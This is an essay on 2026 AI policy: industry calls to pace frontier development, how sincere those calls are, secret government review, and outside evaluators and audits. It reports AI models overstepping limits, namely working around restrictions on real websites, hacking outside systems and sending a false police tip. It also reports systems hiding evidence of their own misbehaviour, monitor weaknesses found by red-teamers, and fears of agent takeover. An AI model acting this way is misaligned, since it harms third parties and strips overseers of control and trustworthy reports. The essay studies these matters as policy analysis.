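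Then in early September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts, which said the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) adds that Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks.

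### Amodei's proposal and Trump's refusal

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

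1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones, a power that none of the three state laws gives an agency.

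Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Other executives disagreed, as Huamani (2026) describes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought each company could set a safe pace for itself and already had good reason to, because it would be liable for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, saw no need for new laws.

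President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to stay ahead of China, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*).

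David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

### What the companies did next

On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

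OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027, with Altman citing safety. But Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products designed to act more independently, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

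Anthropic let in its first outside evaluators and went ahead with its share offering in November. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and slower frontier development overall. Anthropic also announced two delays, which Parekh (2026) describes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it postponed the main training of its next model by at least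 six weeks, from November to January.

### What critics think the companies want

A company can gain from a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its rivals more. If an audit costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue will spend 0.05% of it on the audit, but a start-up with $100 million will spend 20%. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies.

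The exemption undercuts much of Sacks's charge, but a strict safety law could still be harder on some of Anthropic's larger rivals than on Anthropic. These rivals release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making "the case to stop open source". Amodei had said in August that good rules could leave room for open-weight models (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

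Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. This is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company that honestly thought a practice was necessary would also adopt it before asking for a law. Karpf argues more convincingly that even an honest executive may find it easiest to believe in the rules that suit his company.

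An agreement to slow down could also work like a cartel. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $50 billion on their next models, mostly to avoid falling behind each other. If only one cuts its spending to $30 billion, it loses customers. If both cut, they keep their customers and save $20 billion each. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Albergotti (2026) argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

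Companies trying to prevent a disaster would need the same agreement, so the savings don't show why they want it. Who sets the pace and whether outsiders can check it matter more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported a more deliberate pace but said that "a handful of entities" must not control it. The law Heck asked for would give that control to the government, so it would be less like a cartel than a private agreement would. A cartel would also have trouble lasting while Meta refused to join.

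Critics also suspected the companies of seeking publicity. A warning that a product could take over the internet advertises its power to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei gave that warning. Karpf remarks that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors. That warning is poor evidence of either sincerity or publicity-seeking, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus.

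Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that companies knew regulation was coming and supported rules for future systems to head off bolder ones. She noted that OpenAI had asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

Her criticism fit 2023 better than it fits the 2026 proposals, because a testing law or a speed limit would affect models that companies are building now. But Amodei's five principles are still mostly about catastrophic risk. A company could follow all of them and still sell a chatbot that harms teenagers, and most lawsuits against AI companies are about harms to individuals.

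In September 2026 Sacks suggested another motive, telling the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. A company worried about this might want a law that protected it from lawsuits if it followed the rules. But in passages from his second essay that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that complying with an AI law shouldn't shield a company from liability, and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Most of the industry wanted Congress to preempt state laws, so if Anthropic's support for regulation hides another aim, it isn't that one.

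### When a promise is evidence

A promise from an interested party is evidence of sincerity if an insincere party wouldn't find it worth making. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, a degree can show employers that someone is able even if the course taught nothing, because finishing it would take less able people more effort than it is worth to them.

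Suppose people think one AI company in five sincerely cares about safety. Any company gains $100 million if people believe it cares, because that belief brings customers, recruits and friendlier legislators. A six-week delay in training costs a company $300 million. A sincere company values the delay's reduction in risk at $250 million, while an insincere company doesn't value it at all.

| Action | Cost | Benefit to a sincere company | Benefit to an insincere company | Who does it | Chance that a company doing it is sincere |
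|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a pledge | $1 million | $100 million | $100 million | Both | 20% |
| Delay training | $300 million | $350 million | $100 million | Only the sincere | 100% |
| Delay training when being believed is worth $400 million | $300 million | $650 million | $400 million | Both | 20% |

People can't use the pledge to tell which company is sincere, because every company would make it. They can use the delay, unless being believed becomes so valuable that an insincere company would accept the delay too. That could happen just before a share offering, or while Congress is deciding whether to pass a harsh law. People should therefore be most sceptical of a sacrifice when the company has most to gain from their trust.

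Real cases are less clear because outsiders don't know how much a company loses by delaying. If 90% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would delay, a delay raises the chance that a company is sincere from 20% to 43%. People should then take the company more seriously, though it is still probably insincere.

When a company makes a sacrifice to support regulation, that shows only that it believes what it says. The rule it proposes may still be bad, and an insincere company may support a good rule because it hurts a competitor.

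### How costly the companies' commitments were

The White House accord resembles a pledge that commits its signers to little. Amodei, who wanted a slowdown backed by law, signed it, and so did Zuckerberg and Huang, who opposed a coordinated slowdown. A signature therefore can't show which companies would accept real limits. Musk gave up little by endorsing Amodei's essay, and Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers.

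OpenAI gave up more by postponing its share offering. But the weeks after its agents hacked another company may have been a bad time to sell shares anyway, and it could still raise money from private investors.

Anthropic's training delay could hurt the company if it lets a competitor release a better model first. But only Anthropic knows whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November, and in the meantime it can use the computers to serve customers. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. If the delay caused the rise, investors thought it would help the company or at least hurt it less than they had feared. Anthropic had already sold the shares in its offering by then, so the announcement can't have raised the price it received for them.

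The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He could reasonably say that a company waiting 90 days alone would fall behind, while a law would make everyone wait. An insincere company could say the same, so the 14 days are weak evidence of sincerity. Promises are weaker evidence still, because Anthropic has already dropped one pledge to stop. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

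Admissions can be better evidence than promises. Hubinger agreed that his employer had no plan, which brought the company no obvious benefit, and Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe. METR's finding is harder to interpret because it embarrassed an executive who had called for a slowdown but may have pleased investors by showing how fast the company was moving.

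Companies can also show sincerity by supporting rules that would hurt them more than their competitors. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and a law that blocks dangerous models is most likely to block the most advanced ones. A speed limit also hurts a company most if its models are the best at AI research. But if every company has to wait equally long, a leader that is six months ahead stays six months ahead, so the law would slow Anthropic down but might not take away its lead.

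### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

In an August post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei disagreed with people who blame executives' warnings for the public's dislike of AI. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought an advertising campaign would fail because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer", he wrote, and he accepted the criticism that AI companies hadn't yet delivered on their big promises.

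Amodei is probably right about advertising, but general distrust of companies can't explain everything. If people distrusted all companies equally, AI wouldn't have ranked near the top of Morning Consult's list of distrusted businesses. His remedy also addresses only part of the problem. A cure for cancer might win trust for the company that found it, but it wouldn't settle who should decide how much risk the next model may pose. He comes closer to addressing that question in his September essay, where he writes that "society must have a say" in how people use AI.

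### How a company's support changes opinion

Voters sometimes use an unpopular industry's position as a guide. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), by the political scientist Arthur Lupia, reports the results of an exit poll of Los Angeles voters. People who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed voters.

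Opposing whatever the industry supports is a less useful shortcut for voters on AI because the companies disagree. Voters can't use it to decide whether to back a slowdown that Anthropic supports and Meta rejects, and groups funded by AI money took opposing sides in the 2026 elections. If enough voters did rely on this shortcut, a company could also help defeat a rule by praising it.

Distrusted people can still be persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had students read the views of a criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal had little influence when he argued for less power, but when he argued for more, he could be at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. An AI executive who asks for regulation might also be persuasive, but only if people think the rule would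 hurt him. Most people in the CBS News poll thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves, and they may assume that any law the companies want would serve that goal.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people mildly preferred AI rules written by governments to rules written by companies. This is some evidence of how people might react when companies ask for regulation, but endorsing a rule is different from writing one, and the experiment didn't vary what the rule would cost the company.

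A better test would describe the same audit law to everyone and randomly vary what they read about a large AI company. One group would read that the company supports the law, another that the company opposes it, and a third nothing about the company. A fourth group would read that the company supports the law even though the law would delay the company's next model by three months. If the company's endorsement lowered support for the law, but not among people who also read about the delay, campaigners would do better to publicise the burdens a law places on the companies than to advertise their approval.

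## Who can check the companies when the government is also distrusted

Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's training delay cost the company, and they can't answer most questions about AI safety either. A company's staff know what a model did in testing, which warnings managers overruled and how well the company guards the model's weights, but almost nobody else does. The government is the obvious choice to check the companies, but most Americans doubt that it can regulate AI effectively.

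### How distrust can reduce disclosure

Outside experts mostly study the products companies release and the documents they choose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these sources rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Even the company may not have all the evidence. In October METR, the nonprofit evaluator, warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

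The more people distrust a company, the less they can learn from its assurances. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the company announces that it is safe. If she thinks the company would say this about 90% of dangerous models and every safe one, the announcement lowers her estimate only to 47%. An evaluator that would clear only 20% of dangerous models could lower it to 17% by clearing this one. But if she suspects the evaluator is too friendly with the company and would clear 80% of dangerous models, her estimate falls only to 44%.

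Distrust can also make it more expensive for a company to admit that its model has misbehaved. Suppose an admission would cost $40 million in lost customers and legal fees, while getting caught in a cover-up would cost $200 million. Keeping quiet is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If the public becomes more suspicious and an admission costs $80 million, while the cost of getting caught stays the same, that threshold rises to 40%.

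If distrust also doubled the penalty for a cover-up, the threshold would stay at 20%. The damage therefore comes from punishing admissions almost as harshly as cover-ups. A law can counter this by increasing the penalties for hiding incidents or by placing someone inside the company who is likely to find those incidents.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite asked how an agency can get companies to cooperate without being fooled by them. An agency that punishes every fault leads companies to hide information and fight in court, while one that trusts every company lets the worst ones cheat.

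Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that an agency start with persuasion. If a company keeps resisting, the agency moves up to a warning, then a civil fine, then a criminal penalty, then suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it permanently. If the company starts cooperating, the agency moves back down. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Companies cooperate there partly because they know what the agency could do next.

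In the United States, the state and federal governments hold different powers in this pyramid. California, New York and Illinois can demand documents and seek fines, but they can't suspend a dangerous model. A company that earns $100 million a week from a model would lose 100 times as much from a week's suspension as from a $1 million fine. The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could get a model withdrawn, but Congress hasn't given it milder powers, such as fining a company for skipping a safety test.

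Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that cooperation makes capture easier. An inspector who meets the same managers every month can learn which of them to believe, but may also start doing them favours. They therefore wanted a public interest group to have three powers:

- to see everything the regulator sees;
- to take part when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- to enforce the law itself if the regulator won't.

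A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. Other groups could compete for the role, in case the first one also became too friendly with the company.

The consumer group might leak secrets, or it might attack companies over small faults they had disclosed voluntarily, and the companies would then stop disclosing them. Leaks are especially dangerous with AI because the files could describe how to get around a model's safeguards or build a more capable model. Letting a few vetted people read the files in a secure room would reduce that risk. The proposal suits a public that distrusts both the companies and the government, since someone who believes neither OpenAI nor the Commerce Department might still believe a consumer group that had read the same files.

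### The government's unpublished framework

Since 2024, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release with the companies' consent, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

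The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order contained the basic parts of a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

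On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration.

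The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That is a fair description, because any company that saw Anthropic lose its best models for 19 days has a strong reason to agree to whatever the government asks.

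In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the public didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could still share models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

This system partly meets the definition of strict oversight, because a public body examined an industry's products and kept some off the market. But it lacks the legal basis that the FDA and the NRC have, and the president who created it alone can end it the same way.

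Conservatives and libertarians have objected to this kind of discretion too. In the libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the institute's Adam Thierer said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The James Madison Institute warned against holding models "hostage for political concessions". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry now miss the regulation of the Biden years.

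### Whether secret decisions can be legitimate

Voters can remove the president, which gives the government one advantage over the companies. The government also has good reasons to keep some test questions and results secret. A company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass the test, and attackers could use a published list of failures to learn which abilities to look for.

But Abiri treats secrecy as a legitimacy problem in itself, because people can't judge whether someone is using power rightfully if they never hear the reasons. He would accept stable published principles, short explanations of the most important decisions, and a way to challenge them, instead of a full explanation of every decision. The public has none of these for the AI framework.

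American bank regulators don't publish the safety rating they give each bank, but they do publish the criteria, and a bank can appeal its rating. The administration could similarly publish which AI models it reviews, which dangers it looks for and how a company can appeal, while keeping the tests confidential.

Publishing a simple threshold wouldn't be enough. Tech Policy Press argues that computing power is only a first screen, since developers can keep a training run just below the limit or cheaply add dangerous abilities afterwards. It recommends also testing for dangerous abilities and watching for important changes after training, whatever triggers the review.

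A secret review might stop a dangerous model, but it can't do much to reassure people, because a sceptic can't tell whether an approved model passed a hard test or an easy one, or whether the company had connections in the White House. People also seem to trust federal regulation of AI more when their own party holds the presidency, so a system that depends on the president's discretion will probably look worst to the president's opponents.

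### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who is given employee-like access to an AI company to check its safety claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started working this way. The team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

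Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can see this information and tell the public what it implies. Anthropic can't veto reports by METR, one of its evaluators, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

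In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR takes no cash from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. The terms of its work with Anthropic changed greatly within a few months. METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, after Anthropic had the chance to edit the text. The agreement for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic block publication entirely. METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

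| Date published | What METR's staff could examine | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers, one interview, and the model itself for ten working days | Could edit it, but METR approved the final version |
| October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |

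The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, because a company has nothing to redact if the evaluator sees nothing sensitive. Anthropic redacted nothing when it had the most power to do so, and then redacted a great deal under terms that favoured METR. It probably redacted more because METR had seen far more by November.

Access also lets outsiders find faults that a company has missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses.

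### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. They studied benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

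METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. By that measure, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

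The published numbers leave much doubt, and readers can't see the evidence that would reduce it. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to any competitor and might make the AI race more dangerous. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason.

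METR made the redactions less of a problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so Anthropic probably wasn't hiding one decisive number. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but under Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, a second group could read the full version and check whether the redactions were as narrow as Anthropic claimed.

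METR's access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private risk reports differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

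METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so it is unclear whether METR's review prompted the announcement.

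### How independent METR is

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, since a bank can't send its government supervisor away. Gyges makes four main objections:

- **Friendships.** METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and it shares a research centre with some of them.
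- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** The free use of models that METR accepts is worth a lot. METR also received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- **Authority.** Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The friendships would worry anyone who already suspects the industry, even if they never affected a finding. But METR's record is better than you would expect from Gyges's argument, because it has published criticism that a captive evaluator would have had little reason to publish. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, although METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted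 a missing survey answer as a "no".

METR hasn't yet told the public that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to release. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission might hesitate to do so, and outsiders couldn't tell if it did. Peer inspectors in the nuclear industry were backed by a public agency that could close a plant. METR can publish its concerns, but it can't force Anthropic to act on them.

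### A design for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more permanent system in which independent experts would use a company's confidential information to check its safety claims. They would examine the whole company, including its released models, its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | When it is feasible |
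|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited conclusions, mostly about particular systems, that depend heavily on information from the company | Now, as the best current practice |
| 2 | Conclusions about the company as a whole, with more confidential access and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Stronger conclusions that take fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet |
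| 4 | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor in any important way | Not yet |

METR's access in its November work looks closer to level 2 than level 1, but the work covered only one question about the company. Many people suspect that AI companies are lying, and only level 4 would address that suspicion directly, so for now a determined sceptic could still doubt even an excellent audit.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

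The company being audited may also choose an auditor who will go easy on it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with pollution audits of 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

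The same changes would be harder to make for AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but experts don't agree on how to measure the risk that a model will escape human control. Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before they move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits, but most of these safeguards would also restrict auditors.

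### What the Illinois audits will add

When the yearly Illinois audits begin in 2028, large developers won't be able to end outside scrutiny by asking the auditor to leave. But they will still choose and pay the auditor, who may not want to risk losing next year's work by upsetting them.

The audits will also cover less than METR can examine. They test only compliance with the law's framework rules, so a lot depends on what companies promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

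Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. An auditor can't easily find that a company broke a promise to consider something, so an audit requirement could even encourage companies to make vaguer promises. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Legislators could therefore demand much more specific frameworks while requiring only what at least one company has already done.

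METR's embedded assessors can investigate a problem using a company's confidential data, but only while the company allows it. Illinois auditors will have legal backing but a narrower question to answer. Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to give auditors the kind of access METR has, having a public body assign the auditors, and sending that body the unredacted reports. People who distrust the government would still have to trust that body, unless an independent group could read the reports too.

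### Whether candour pays

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a disclosure that gave the public a chance to reward candour. The company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

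In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune and The Business Times covered the story, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police objected to the delay in disclosure, which gives companies a reason to look for incidents sooner and report them faster. The reporting deadlines in state laws serve the same purpose. But a less honest executive could conclude that keeping quiet is safer, since hardly anyone would have noticed one more spam message on a police website, and Anthropic got headlines about AI misbehaviour because it told people.

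The disclosure doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors, who bought its shares in a record offering six weeks later. There is also little sign that it made people trust the company more. OpenAI's experience is more discouraging, since the states suing it are using its own admissions as evidence.

Research on trials suggests that candour helps when a damaging fact would come out anyway. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) found that mock jurors judged a defendant less harshly when his own lawyer revealed such a fact than when the prosecutor did. A company that finds an incident in its own records can instead keep it secret, and if discovery is unlikely enough, no amount of public goodwill towards honest companies will outweigh the benefit of silence. An evaluator with access to those records makes silence riskier, provided that the evaluator is free to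 report what it finds.
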